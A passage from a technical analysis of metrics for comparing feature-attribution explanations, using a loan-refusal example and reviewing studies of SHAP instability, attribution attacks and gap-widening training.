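Set-based metrics ignore the order inside the top k. If the leading feature drops to third place, the top-3 Jaccard distance is still 0. The simplest metric that accounts for order is rank agreement, but moving one feature can reduce it to 0. Suppose a short time in the job rises from last place in A to first, and every other feature moves down one place. The new top three still contains missed payments and low savings, so feature agreement is 0.67. Rank agreement is 0 because neither feature is in its old place.

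Spearman's correlation uses the distance that each feature moves. If Dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks, and there are no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6ΣDᵢ² / (d(d² − 1)).

Between A and B, missed payments and loan duration keep the same ranks. Low savings moves from second to sixth, job tenure from sixth to second, loan size from third to fifth and other open loans from fifth to third. The squared rank differences add up to 16 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 40, so the correlation is 1 − 240/210, or −0.14.

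Kendall's correlation depends on how many pairs of features A and B rank in the same order. They agree on the five pairs that include missed payments and disagree on the other ten, which gives (5 − 10)/15, or −0.33. Pairwise rank agreement is the same count on a different scale, with 5 of 15 pairs in the same order. By both correlations, A and B are slightly less similar than unrelated rankings would be, although they agree on the feature that accounts for most of the refusal.

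The opposite error is more likely in long lists. Both correlations give a swap between neighbours the same weight wherever it occurs, and in a long list a single swap barely changes either one. The table shows three changes to a ranking of twenty features.

| Change | Spearman | Kendall | Top-3 Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second place swap | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0 |
| Nineteenth and twentieth place swap | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0 |
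| Places 1–3 trade with places 4–6 | 0.959 | 0.905 | 1 |

In the last row, the two explanations share no top-three feature, yet their Spearman correlation would pass as excellent agreement. A refused applicant shown only the top three features would get two completely different explanations. Whole-list correlations can therefore hide the same problem as value distances, so using a rank-based metric does not guarantee that a study has measured what readers see.

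The order also depends on whether we rank by signed or absolute values. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows two attribution vectors with identical absolute values whose Spearman correlation is 1.00 and whose Pearson correlation is −0.83, so some of their signs must differ. Conversely, adding 0.2 to every entry of (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) gives (−0.1, 0.3, 0.4). These two vectors have a Pearson correlation of 1, but the first feature falls from first place to last by absolute value.

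Schwarzschild and colleagues also found a way around the previous section's objection that ranks provide no useful gradient for training. They replaced exact ranks with soft ranks, which change continuously with the attributions, and trained models to increase a mixture of Spearman's and Pearson's correlations between two gradient-based explanations. On a dataset of California house prices, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent on new data. It also rose from 56 to 79 per cent between SmoothGrad and LIME, a pair they had not used in training. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Value scores are still simpler to train against.

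In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), an influential early study of image attributions, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for tiny changes to an image that disrupt the attribution map without changing the predicted class. One of their attacks lowers the attributions of the pixels that were originally in the top k. They measured the disruption with a rank-based metric (Spearman's correlation over all pixels) and a set-based one (top-k intersection, the share of the original top-k pixels that remain in the top k). Using both makes sense because an image has thousands of unimportant pixels, whose order can dominate the correlation but does not affect the intersection.

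The definition of a feature also matters for images. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and SHAP when the features were large patches. They found a rank correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad when the features were individual pixels. The two comparisons involve different methods, so feature size may not fully explain the difference.

### Giving the top more weight

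Top-weighted scores are meant to combine the advantages of sets and correlations by using the whole order but giving the first places the most weight. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the first feature in each ranking, then the first two, then the first three and so on. The overlap at depth l is the number of shared features divided by l, and its weight is (1 − p)pˡ⁻¹, where p is between 0 and 1. Hwang and colleagues use a finite version with p = 1 − 1/d, which is 5/6 for the loan example.

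| Depth | Shared by A and B | Overlap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.139 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 4 | 4/5 | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The contributions add up to 0.454. The weights add up to only 1 − p⁶, so the finite version adds a closing term of p⁶, or 0.335, to make identical rankings score exactly 1. The RBO of A and B is therefore 0.79, and the corresponding distance is 0.21.

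An RBO of 0.79 suggests much better agreement than the Jaccard distance of 0.8 does, but part of the score is automatic. Every pair of rankings receives the closing term, so the score can't fall below it. The actual minimum is higher, because two prefixes that each cover more than half the features must overlap. A complete reversal of A gives the lowest possible RBO, 0.51, so 0.79 is only a little over halfway between the worst possible score and perfect agreement. Longer lists have much the same problem, since p^d with p = 1 − 1/d approaches 0.37 as the number of features grows.

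RBO does give more weight to differences at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. With twenty features and p = 0.95, swapping the first two lowers it to 0.95, while swapping the last two lowers it only to 0.999. Swapping the top three features with the next three lowers RBO to 0.83, compared with 0.96 for Spearman's correlation. Still, 0.95 is a high score for two explanations that disagree about the most important feature.

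If we imagine a reader going down the ranking, p is the chance that they go on from one place to the next, and they look at 1/(1 − p) places on average. Setting p = 1 − 1/d therefore describes someone who looks at as many places as there are features, not someone who reads a short list. A reader who looks at three places on average would have p = 2/3. This smaller p gives the first places more weight and lowers the floor, so that a complete reversal of A scores 0.23 instead of 0.51.

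The choice of p can even change which of two rankings is less consistent with A. Suppose another ranking differs from A only in that the first two features are swapped. With p = 5/6, this ranking scores 0.83 and B scores 0.79, so B is less consistent with A. With p = 2/3, the swapped ranking scores 0.67 and B scores 0.73, so the swapped ranking is less consistent. An RBO score is therefore hard to interpret when a study doesn't report p.

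Average overlap, one of the scores in the study by Gan and colleagues, avoids this parameter. It stops at depth k and weights each depth up to k equally. For A and B at k = 3, it is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.61. The early places still matter more because they are part of every later prefix. One of the study's tables labels the score "Adjusted Overlap", but the formula does not adjust for chance.

### Top-k distances and ties

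Another approach keeps the order within the top k and treats the remaining features as tied. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, use such a distance, developed by Fagin and colleagues, to compare methods that score the columns of a database. Every feature outside the top k gets the average of the remaining ranks, (d + k + 1)/2, and the distance is the sum of the absolute rank differences. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues divide this distance by its value for two disjoint top-k sets and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity.

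With six features and k = 3, the features outside the top three all get rank 5. From A to B, low savings moves from 2 to 5 and job tenure from 5 to 2. Loan size moves from 3 to 5 and other open loans from 5 to 3. The differences add up to 10. Two disjoint top-three sets would give 18, so the similarity is 1 − 10/18, or 0.44.

Gan and colleagues use a top-k version of Kendall's measure, which compares pairs of features instead. The top three of A and B contain five different features, which form ten pairs. The four pairs that include missed payments are in the same order in both lists. In another four, such as low savings and job tenure, each list includes only one of the two features, and the lists imply opposite orders. In the last two pairs, one list contains both features and the other contains neither, so their order in the other list is unknown. The measure assigns these pairs a fixed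 penalty that the researcher has to choose.

Ties can also occur inside the top k. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found that some of their importance scores were almost equal, so they put features in the same bucket when their scores differed by no more than 1 per cent of the range between the highest and lowest score. All the features in a bucket got the same average rank. In A, that threshold is 0.0036, too small to merge any features. With a threshold of 6 per cent, the five lesser features would form a single bucket in both A and B, and the two explanations would count as identical. The threshold makes the score depend on the attribution values as well as the ranks.

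Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found that most methods agreed well on regression tasks, with higher similarity at larger k, and agreed less on classification tasks. At least part of the increase with k comes from how the score works. Once k is more than half the number of features, two top-k sets must overlap, so the similarity cannot reach 0. When k covers every feature, even a complete reversal has a similarity of 0.5, and random rankings average about 0.67. This problem does not affect the comparison between regression and classification, because each database supplied one task of each type, with the same number of columns for both.

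### A score that weights values by rank

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a hybrid metric, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). They argue that a new top feature changes how a business understands a prediction, whereas swapping the 14th and 15th features does not matter. CIES weights the absolute change in each feature's attribution by 1/r, where r is the feature's rank in the original explanation, and adds up the weighted changes. It then divides this sum by the weighted sum of the original attributions and subtracts the result from 1, setting any negative score to 0. The score averages the changes over several slightly perturbed copies of the input.

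Although CIES starts from the importance of the top features, it gives similar results to the value metrics on the loan example. With A as the original explanation and only one perturbed copy, CIES is 0.96 for B and 0.31 for C. The features that change rank in B have small attributions, so their changes add little to the weighted sum.

The weights also depend only on the old ranks, which produces odd results. Suppose that C is the original and the attribution for a short time in the job doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. This feature moves from last place to first, but CIES falls only to 0.95. If missed payments instead rises by the same amount, from 0.07 to 0.11, it just extends its lead, but CIES falls to 0.73. Averaging the old and new weights would reduce this problem. The score is also asymmetric, because it divides by the weighted sum of the original attributions only. The change from A to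 C scores 0.31, while the change from C to A scores 0.

Văduva and colleagues tested CIES on data about customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover. They report that it separated cases better than an unweighted version in all 24 combinations of dataset, model and data treatment. But a comparison between two formulas doesn't establish that managers or applicants would judge the same explanations to be unstable.

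### The change from A to C

CIES detects the difference between A and C because it still uses the attribution values. The other scores in this section do not detect it, unless a tie threshold makes them depend on those values. Between A and C, feature agreement, both rank correlations and RBO are all 1, and Jaccard distance is 0.

A supporter of rank-based metrics could reply that the applicant wouldn't see the difference, since a notice listing four reasons would be the same for A and C. But the data scientists in the online study saw the size of each attribution, so they would have seen the longest bar shrink by more than four fifths.

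The problem can also arise when the same method is rerun on the same model. SHAP values for the refusal must add up to 0.65, but a rerun could reach that total with almost equal contributions of about 0.11 each, in the same order as in A. Every score that uses only the order would then show perfect consistency with A, even though missed payments had lost almost all of its lead and the next small change in the values could put another feature first.

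## When a small change in values reorders the top features

A small change in the values can alter the top-k set when the gap is small. The gap is the difference in absolute attribution between the last feature in the set and the first one outside it. In A, the gap is 0.34 at k = 1 but only 0.005 at every larger k. It would therefore take a large change to move missed payments out of first place, but a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point can change which features come next.

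### How large a change is safe

Call the gap g. For the top-k set to change, some feature outside it has to catch up with some feature inside it, and those two are at least g apart. If their absolute attributions change by x and y, then x + y must be at least g. The cheapest way to do this, measured by the Euclidean size √(x² + y²), is to move both features by g/2 towards each other, which gives a size of g/√2. Two guarantees follow:

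- A change with a Euclidean size below g/√2 cannot alter the top-k set.
- If every attribution moves by less than g/2, the top-k set cannot change either, however many of them move.

At k = 3, a change to A preserves the top three features if its Euclidean size is below 0.0035 or if every attribution changes by less than 0.0025. B is 0.032 from A, nine times the Euclidean limit, so their closeness does not guarantee the same top three. At k = 1 the Euclidean limit is 0.24, so B must have the same top feature as A. The fixed total of SHAP values does not raise these limits, because the smallest change that reorders two features lowers one attribution by as much as it raises the other, which leaves the total unchanged.

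*PAGR* (2026), a paper on document retrieval for language models, proves the second guarantee for the scores that decide which items a system retrieves. It recommends reporting the gap at the boundary as well as the scores. It adds that a systematically biased scoring model is perfectly stable, so a wide gap is not evidence that the top set is right. *MCIR* applies the same reasoning to pairs of features. If estimation error moves each score by at most η, two features can change order only if their scores are within 2η of each other. *MCIR* also assumes that the share of pairs whose scores differ by less than t is at most M·t for some constant M, so at most a share 2Mη of pairs can change order.

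Explanations that are farther apart than the safe distance can still have the same top features. C lies 0.33 from A, beyond the safe distance for every k, yet has the same ranking. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar mismatch between distance and ranking in two altered versions of one explanation. The version closer to the original in Euclidean distance kept only two of the top three features, while the more distant one kept all three. In a similar pair of image explanations, the closer version kept 36 per cent of the top 50 pixels and the more distant one kept 92 per cent.

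Cosine similarity has a safe zone too. The top-k set of an attribution vector a cannot change as long as the cosine stays above

√(1 − g²/(2‖a‖²)),

where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. For A, this threshold is 0.82 at k = 1 and 0.99996 at k = 3. The cosine of 0.997 between A and B therefore guarantees the leading feature but not the top three. A study that rounds its cosines to three decimal places cannot give a guarantee for the top three at all, since 0.99996 rounds to 1.

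When the gaps are too small to guarantee a full ranking, part of it may still be guaranteed. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) lets the output values stored in a tree model vary within intervals and works out which features keep their order. It analyses the difference between two attributions directly, which can give a narrower range than analysing each separately, because both depend on the same stored values and some of the variation cancels. Its experiments use a simpler test, which ranks one feature above another only if the first feature's lowest possible attribution exceeds the second's highest. This can produce a ranking in tiers. If every attribution in A could vary by 0.02 in either direction, missed payments would form the first tier and the other five features the second, and this ordering also holds for B.

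### How one dominant feature keeps the correlation high

The Pearson correlation between A and B is still 0.995 because missed payments supplies nearly all the variance. In A, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.10233. Differences among the five lesser features account for only 0.00025 of that total (0.24 per cent), and the rest comes from the gap between missed payments and the other five. Reversing the order of the lesser features makes their 0.24 per cent contribution to the correlation negative, which lowers the correlation by twice that amount, from 1 to 0.995, and no other rearrangement of those five values would lower it further.

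The size of the leading attribution therefore determines how much the rest of the list can affect the Pearson correlation. If missed payments had an attribution of 0.10 instead of 0.40 in both explanations, the same reversal would lower the correlation to 0.79. The Euclidean distance would still be 0.032, and every rank-based and set-based score would stay the same.

This is acceptable to someone who only wants the main reason for the refusal, because the dominant feature is the same in both explanations. It is a problem for a notice that lists four reasons, three of which come from features that hardly affect the score.

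### How a long tail keeps the correlation high

A high correlation doesn't guarantee the leading feature either. Suppose a spam filter blocks a 50-word email, and two explanations of that decision differ only in the four words that matter:

| Word | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| prize | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| claim | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| urgent | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| account | 0.08 | 0.11 |

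The other 46 words have the same attributions in both explanations, falling in equal steps from 0.00046 to 0.00001. The top word changes from "prize" to "account", and the two explanations have no top-two words in common. The next table compares the scores for the four important words with those for the whole email.

| Score | Four words | All 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −1 | 0.97 |
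| Spearman's correlation | −1 | 0.999 |
| Kendall's correlation | −1 | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Top-2 Jaccard distance | 1 | 1 |

Adding 46 irrelevant words moves Pearson and the two rank correlations from perfect disagreement to near-perfect agreement. Pearson rises because the irrelevant words pull the mean towards zero, which leaves all four important words far above it in both explanations. The rank correlations rise because most pairs of words now include at least one irrelevant word, and those pairs are all in the same order in both explanations. Cosine was already high for the four important words alone because their values are so similar, and the added words hardly affect it because it doesn't subtract a mean.

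The tail can also make rank correlations too low. Its attributions are so small that their order would probably change on every run. If the second explanation put the 46 tail words in random order, Spearman's correlation would drop to about 0.22 on average, mostly because of words that no reader looks at, while Pearson's would stay at 0.97.

Restricting the comparison to the important features avoids both errors. *Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark of attribution methods for time series, computes Jaccard similarity only for the 10 per cent of points with the highest attributions, on the grounds that only the important points matter. It still computes the Pearson and Spearman correlations over the whole series, so points with low attributions can affect them. Chen and colleagues object more generally that any similarity computed from all features can be high when the top features are entirely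 different. Hwang and colleagues give the same warning about Euclidean distance.

### How often noise reverses a pair

The guarantees above cover the worst case. For sampling noise, it is more useful to know how often two features change places. Suppose their true attributions are D apart, and each run adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of them. The observed difference then has mean D and standard deviation s√2, so a run reverses the pair with probability

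p = Φ(−D/(s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two runs disagree about the order when exactly one of them reverses it, which has probability 2p(1 − p).

| True gap D | A run reverses the pair | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5s | 36% | 46% |
| s | 24% | 36% |
| 2s | 8% | 14% |
| 3s | 2% | 3% |

If the values in A are the true attributions and s is 0.005, neighbouring features below missed payments are s apart. Each neighbouring pair would then change order in 36 per cent of comparisons between runs. The values would still look almost perfectly consistent, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.999.

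The top-3 set is more likely to change than the order of any single pair, because several pairs have one feature inside the set and one outside. The set changes whenever any of the three lower features overtakes low savings or loan size. With noise of half a percentage point, it would differ from the true set in at least 24 per cent of runs, the share in which loan duration overtakes loan size, and in at most 43 per cent, the sum of the probabilities for all six pairs. Missed payments would almost never lose first place, because it is 68 standard deviations ahead of low savings.

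Real SHAP noise isn't fully independent across features, because the attributions have to add up to a fixed total. If six features with equal noise share this constraint, an error in one tends to come with opposite errors in the others. This raises the probability that two runs disagree about the order of two features one standard deviation apart from 36 to 38 per cent. Errors that raise or lower both features together make disagreement less likely, because they don't change the gap between them. Conti and colleagues avoid assuming a particular noise distribution by using repeated runs to measure how well the attributions of different features separate.

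Averaging n independent runs reduces the standard deviation of an attribution from s to s/√n. Bringing the probability of a reversal below 5 per cent takes six runs for two features whose attributions differ by s, and 22 runs if they differ by half as much. Each halving of the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, and no number of runs can settle the order of two features with exactly equal attributions.

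Letting the number of reasons vary does not solve this problem. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) considers a rule that adds features, largest first, until their share of the total reaches a threshold. It proves that the number of selected features rarely changes between runs if the noise is small compared with the distance between the cumulative shares and the threshold. The proof assumes that the attributions are independent and always sum to 1, although random attributions cannot satisfy both conditions exactly. Even when the number of features stays the same, the features can change. B contains the same six values as A in a different order, so any threshold selects the same number of features from both. With a threshold of 75 per cent, both refusals would have three reasons, but two of the three would be different.

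### Wang and Kong's reply

Someone who prefers value scores can accept all these examples and still argue that they are exceptions. The best support for this position comes from Wang and Kong, who prove that if one of two vectors has a higher cosine similarity with the original explanation, it also has a higher expected Kendall's correlation with it. The theorem assumes that the vectors have no negative entries and that a specific chain of operations connects them. It concerns only the expected correlation, so individual exceptions are still possible.

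A simpler case helps explain why such a relationship should hold. If an explanation is rotated by a fixed angle in a random direction, two features swap order when the random part of the change outweighs the gap between them. A larger angle means a lower cosine and a larger random part, so every pair becomes more likely to swap. Kendall's correlation decreases as more pairs swap, so on average it falls as the cosine falls.

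In the same setting, a single comparison can differ from the average because its result depends on the direction in which the explanation changed. B has a cosine of 0.997 with A and a Kendall's correlation of −0.33, while C has a cosine of only 0.74 and a Kendall's correlation of 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but anyone who used cosine to choose the explanation with the more similar ranking would choose the wrong one. The average is also a poor guide when someone has chosen the change deliberately, as in an attribution attack.

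Even a much stronger guarantee about Kendall's correlation would not ensure that the top feature or the top-k set stays the same, because changes at the top of a long list barely affect the correlation. If the top-ranked pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image dropped to last place and the others kept their order, Kendall's correlation would fall by only 0.005. The cosine penalty did increase the overlap of the top 100 pixels in some, but not all, of Wang and Kong's MNIST experiments.

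Wang and Kong also use an image example to argue against distances. Two altered attribution maps are equally far from the original in L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences), but their Kendall's correlations with it are very different. A similar argument applies to cosine. If we reduce missed payments in A from 0.40 to about 0.31 and change nothing else, the new explanation has a cosine of 0.997 with A, the same as B. Its Kendall's correlation with A is 1, while B's is −0.33.

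Wang and Kong object to Pearson correlation because dividing by the standard deviations makes it unreliable when the attributions vary little. For the five lesser features of A and B, for example, Pearson correlation is −1 while cosine similarity is 0.96. If the reversed order is only noise, cosine gives the more sensible result. But Kendall's correlation is also −1 here, so in the very case they object to, Pearson reflects the change in ranking and cosine does not. Their objection therefore depends on treating swaps between nearly equal features as unimportant, which is hard to reconcile with using Kendall's correlation as the measure of success.

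### Training models to have wider gaps

If small gaps cause the reordering, one remedy is to train the model so that its explanations have larger gaps. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents R2ET, which does this for gradient explanations by adding two terms to the usual training loss. The first rewards large gaps between each top-k feature and each feature outside the top k. The second penalizes the model's curvature, meaning how quickly its gradients change as the input changes.

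The two terms correspond to the two parts of a safe distance for the input. Chen and colleagues prove that two features keep their order as long as the input moves by less than the gap between them divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can change. The smallest such ratio over all pairs is the safe distance for the whole ranking. If a gap is 0.005 and can shrink by at most 0.05 per unit of input, the two features keep their order under any input change smaller than 0.1. Earlier defences reduced only the curvature, which makes the gap shrink more slowly but doesn't help much if the gap was tiny to begin with.

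To test the method, Chen and colleagues ran two attacks on each model. Both change the input slightly without changing the predicted class. The distance attack is designed to maximize the Euclidean distance between the explanations before and after the change, while the rank attack is designed to close the gaps around the top k. The table gives the percentage of the original top-k features that stayed in the top k, with k = 8 for the first three datasets and k = 50 for the rest. The last three columns are for models trained with a curvature penalty, a gap reward or both.

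| Dataset | No defence, distance attack | No defence, rank attack | Curvature, rank attack | Gaps, rank attack | Both, rank attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 87.7 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank (marketing) | 94.0 | 83.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 99.7 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST (digits) | 64.0 | 59.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 68.3 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
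| ROCT (medical images) | 77.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| ADHD (graphs) | 81.1 | 45.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP (graphs) | 88.9 | 69.4 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

The first two columns are direct evidence that distance and top-k overlap measure different things. On ADHD, the distance attack left 81 per cent of the top 50 features in place, while the rank attack left only 46 per cent. These explanations would have seemed fairly robust if tested only with the distance attack. On COMPAS, the distance attack displaced almost none of the top features. But the difference between the attacks was negligible on Adult. On ROCT, the distance attack displaced more of the top features than the rank attack did for eight of the nine models tested, all except the undefended one.

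The case for rewarding gaps is strongest on the tabular datasets. There, the curvature penalty alone did slightly worse than no defence, and the gap reward alone improved every result. The rise in overlap from 83 to 100 per cent on the Bank data is large, even though two random sets of eight of its 18 features would share 44 per cent on average. On the two sets of ordinary images, most of the improvement came from the curvature penalty. Adding the gap reward gained half a point on MNIST and lost two points on CIFAR-10. On BP, the curvature penalty alone gave the best result, but that model was less accurate than the others.

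Chen and colleagues also averaged the gaps around the top k for individual COMPAS inputs, over the path from the original input to the changed one, and called this average the thickness of the explanation. Thickness correlated at 0.89 with the number of steps the rank attack needed to reverse its first pair, while curvature correlated at only 0.06. This supports the claim that gaps determine how easily the top features change, at least for gradient explanations of one model.

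The benefit doesn't always carry over to other explanation methods. Chen and colleagues trained their models with plain gradients and explained them with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. With integrated gradients on Adult, 72 per cent of the top features survived without any defence, but only 54 to 57 per cent survived with the four versions of R2ET. This contradicts their report that some version of R2ET performed best whatever the explanation method.

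R2ET also doesn't use any information about which features should be at the top. Each training step reinforces the ranking from the step before, so R2ET could make a misleading ranking more stable as easily as a good one. It also changes the model rather than the explanation method. Wider gaps would reduce disagreement between SHAP reruns too, if the noise stayed the same, but a bank whose model is already in use would have to retrain it to get them. Without retraining, the bank can only reduce the noise, and the computation this takes grows with the inverse square of the gap.

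## How often top features change across repeated SHAP runs

How noisy SHAP attributions are depends on the model, the data and the sampling budget, so how often the top features change has to be measured. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on four datasets and report that the top features often changed while the Euclidean distance between runs stayed small, which they call an "illusion of stability". Their evidence that the top features change is good, but the contrast with Euclidean distance is weaker because it depends on two thresholds that are not equally strict.

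### Five runs for each input

Two of the datasets, German Credit (16 features) and Give Me Some Credit (10 features), are about credit risk. Diabetes (8 features) is about diagnosing the disease, and ACS Income (8 features) is about predicting income from US census data. On each dataset, Hwang and colleagues trained five classes of model and explained the predictions using 100 background rows. They give the fullest results for FT-Transformer, a neural network that adapts the transformer architecture to tabular data.

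The experiments varied two random seeds separately. Changing the explainer seed while keeping the trained model shows the effect of rerunning SHAP, and changing the model seed shows the effect of retraining. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning did on German Credit and Diabetes, while rerunning changed them more on the two larger datasets. The paper cautions that this comparison doesn't establish dataset size as the cause. Overlap between background samples may contribute to the difference. The Diabetes training set has only 313 rows, so two random backgrounds of 100 rows share about 32 of them, which makes the reruns more alike. The figures below are all for reruns of a fixed model.

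The study runs SHAP five times on each input and compares every pair of runs. That gives ten comparisons per input, or 90,000 for the 9,000 test borrowers in Give Me Some Credit. These comparisons are far from independent. The study lists only five explainer seeds, which suggests that all the borrowers share the same five background samples. If so, one unusual sample would affect four of the ten comparisons for every borrower, and the percentages are less precise than the number of comparisons implies.

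### Two null models

A Euclidean distance of 0.05 or a Jaccard distance of 0.5 is hard to judge without a baseline. Hwang and colleagues therefore calculate the average distance between two randomly generated explanations, using one random process for values and another for rankings.

The null model for values is a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a fixed total at random among the features. Let T be the sum of the absolute attributions and d the number of features. The first r features, where r is d/3 rounded down, receive a share ρ of the total on average, divided equally among them. The other features split the rest equally, again on average. A further parameter, κ, controls how closely each random split follows these averages, with higher values giving less variation. For two independent splits X and Y, the expected squared distance is

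E‖X − Y‖² = 2T²/(κ + 1) · [1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)].

The reference distance is the square root of this quantity. The study sets T to 0.4 and varies ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 and κ from 5 to 15.

For rankings, the study uses the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of features it reverses relative to a central ranking. A ranking that reverses m pairs has a probability proportional to qᵐ, where q is between 0 and 1. The study uses values of q from 0.3 to 0.5. If q = 0.3 and explanation A's order is the central ranking, an order that swaps two neighbouring features is 0.3 times as likely as A's own order. The study treats two reruns as independent draws around the same central ranking and uses the average distance between such draws as the reference.

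Each range of parameters produces a range of reference distances, and the threshold is at the lower end. For the top-3 Jaccard distance on German Credit, the threshold is 0.298, the distance the Mallows model gives at q = 0.3. The main result, exceedance, is the percentage of comparisons with a distance above the threshold.

### Changes in the top three and the leading feature

The table shows the results for FT-Transformer with randomly sampled background rows. The last two columns, which need no null model, show the share of pairs of runs with different top features and the share of inputs for which the five runs do not all have the same top feature.

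| Dataset | Euclidean exceedance | Top-3 exceedance | Different leading feature (pairs) | Different leading feature (inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0% | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 0% | 24% | not given | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0% | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The Euclidean figures are rounded, but with 100 or more background rows, the highest unrounded figure for this model is only 0.20 per cent across all the sampling methods tested.

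Leading-feature churn is about ten times as high on Give Me Some Credit as on German Credit. Among the borrowers whose five runs disagreed at all, an average of 6.3 of the ten pairs of runs had different leading features. That is too many to come from an occasional stray run, since one run differing from the other four would make only four pairs disagree. It is slightly more than the six pairs that a three-to-two split would produce. If every run picked the leading feature by tossing a coin between two candidates, half of all pairs would disagree on average.

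On German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature usually stays the same, and most changes occur lower in the ranking. Averaged over four ways of choosing the background rows, the German Credit top-k set differs in 14 per cent of comparisons at k = 2, 26 per cent at k = 3, 36 per cent at k = 4 and 46 per cent at k = 5. A lender that listed four reasons for a refusal, ranked by absolute attribution, would get a different set of reasons in more than a third of comparisons. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature changes in 43 per cent of comparisons, and the top-k set differs in 53 per cent at k = 2 and 49 per cent at k = 3.

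An earlier version of the paper explained the German Credit result by one dominant feature followed by a group of almost equally important ones. Averages over many applicants don't measure the gaps between feature attributions in any one explanation, so the current version says only that the small average attributions of several unstable features are consistent with small fluctuations changing the ranking.

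A similar pattern of instability appeared with permutation SHAP, which adds features in random orders instead of fitting a regression to sampled coalitions. On Diabetes, Hwang and colleagues also tested conditional Shapley values, which account for the dependence between features when filling in absent ones. The leading feature differed in 5.2 per cent of pairs for FT-Transformer, against 7.1 per cent with ordinary SHAP, and in 5.8 per cent for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler neural network, against 9.0 per cent. The conditional method also used a different estimator with its own sampling settings, so the improvement may not come from conditioning itself.

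The top features changed much more often in a test with many more features. The Arrhythmia dataset has 278 features, and the software selected only ten to receive non-zero attributions in each explanation. Depending on the model and sampling method, the leading feature differed in 34 to 38 per cent of pairs of runs, and the top-3 set differed in 78 to 84 per cent. Much of this came from the selection step. In 64 to 78 per cent of the pairs with different top-3 sets, at least one of the differing features was missing from the other run's ten. Covering 278 features with only 1,024 coalitions is a severe test of SHAP, so these results are weak evidence about a loan model with a dozen features.

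### How strict the two thresholds are

With ten features, the lower end of the Dirichlet range gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125. A shift of attribution from one feature to another would exceed this threshold only if it were larger than about 0.09, a little over a fifth of the assumed total of 0.4. In a credit model, that is nine percentage points of risk.

The threshold for the top-3 Jaccard distance is much easier to exceed. It is below 0.5, the minimum distance between two different top-3 sets, so changing a single member is always enough. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. Top-3 exceedance therefore measures only how often the top-3 set changes, and the null model does not affect the figure.

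In the loan example, the Euclidean test is much harder to fail than the Jaccard test. With six features, the Euclidean threshold would be 0.116. B is 0.032 from A, so it would pass the Euclidean test, but it would fail the Jaccard test. Even a change of less than 0.004 in Euclidean distance, about a thirtieth of the threshold, can alter A's top three and so fail the Jaccard test. With thresholds this far apart, we would expect results of 0 per cent on one test and 28 per cent on the other even if both metrics were equally good at detecting instability.

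Choosing the lower end of the range also matters because at q = 0.5, the upper end, the average Jaccard distance under the Mallows model is about 0.5. Whether a single replaced feature exceeded the threshold would then depend on the third decimal place.

The explanations were more stable than the null model, although the word "exceedance" can also suggest the opposite. The threshold is an average, so individual pairs can easily lie above it. If the rankings came from a Mallows model with q = 0.3, the top-3 sets would differ in 57 per cent of pairs, but the observed rates are 24 to 49 per cent. Give Me Some Credit comes close to the null model's rate, and the other three datasets have about half that rate.

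Part of the contrast remains by this standard. Two draws from the Dirichlet model would also exceed their threshold fairly often, yet SHAP runs almost never did. The values therefore vary much less than their null model, while the top-3 sets on Give Me Some Credit vary almost as much as theirs. But the Dirichlet model represents more instability than the Mallows model. With ten features, it gives the first three the same average importance, so the leading feature would differ in just over two-thirds of pairs, compared with 46 per cent in the Mallows model with q = 0.3. The values look more stable partly because they are compared with a less stable null model. A fairer test would draw random attribution vectors from one model, compute both distances on the same draws, and set each threshold so that the same share of random pairs exceeded it.

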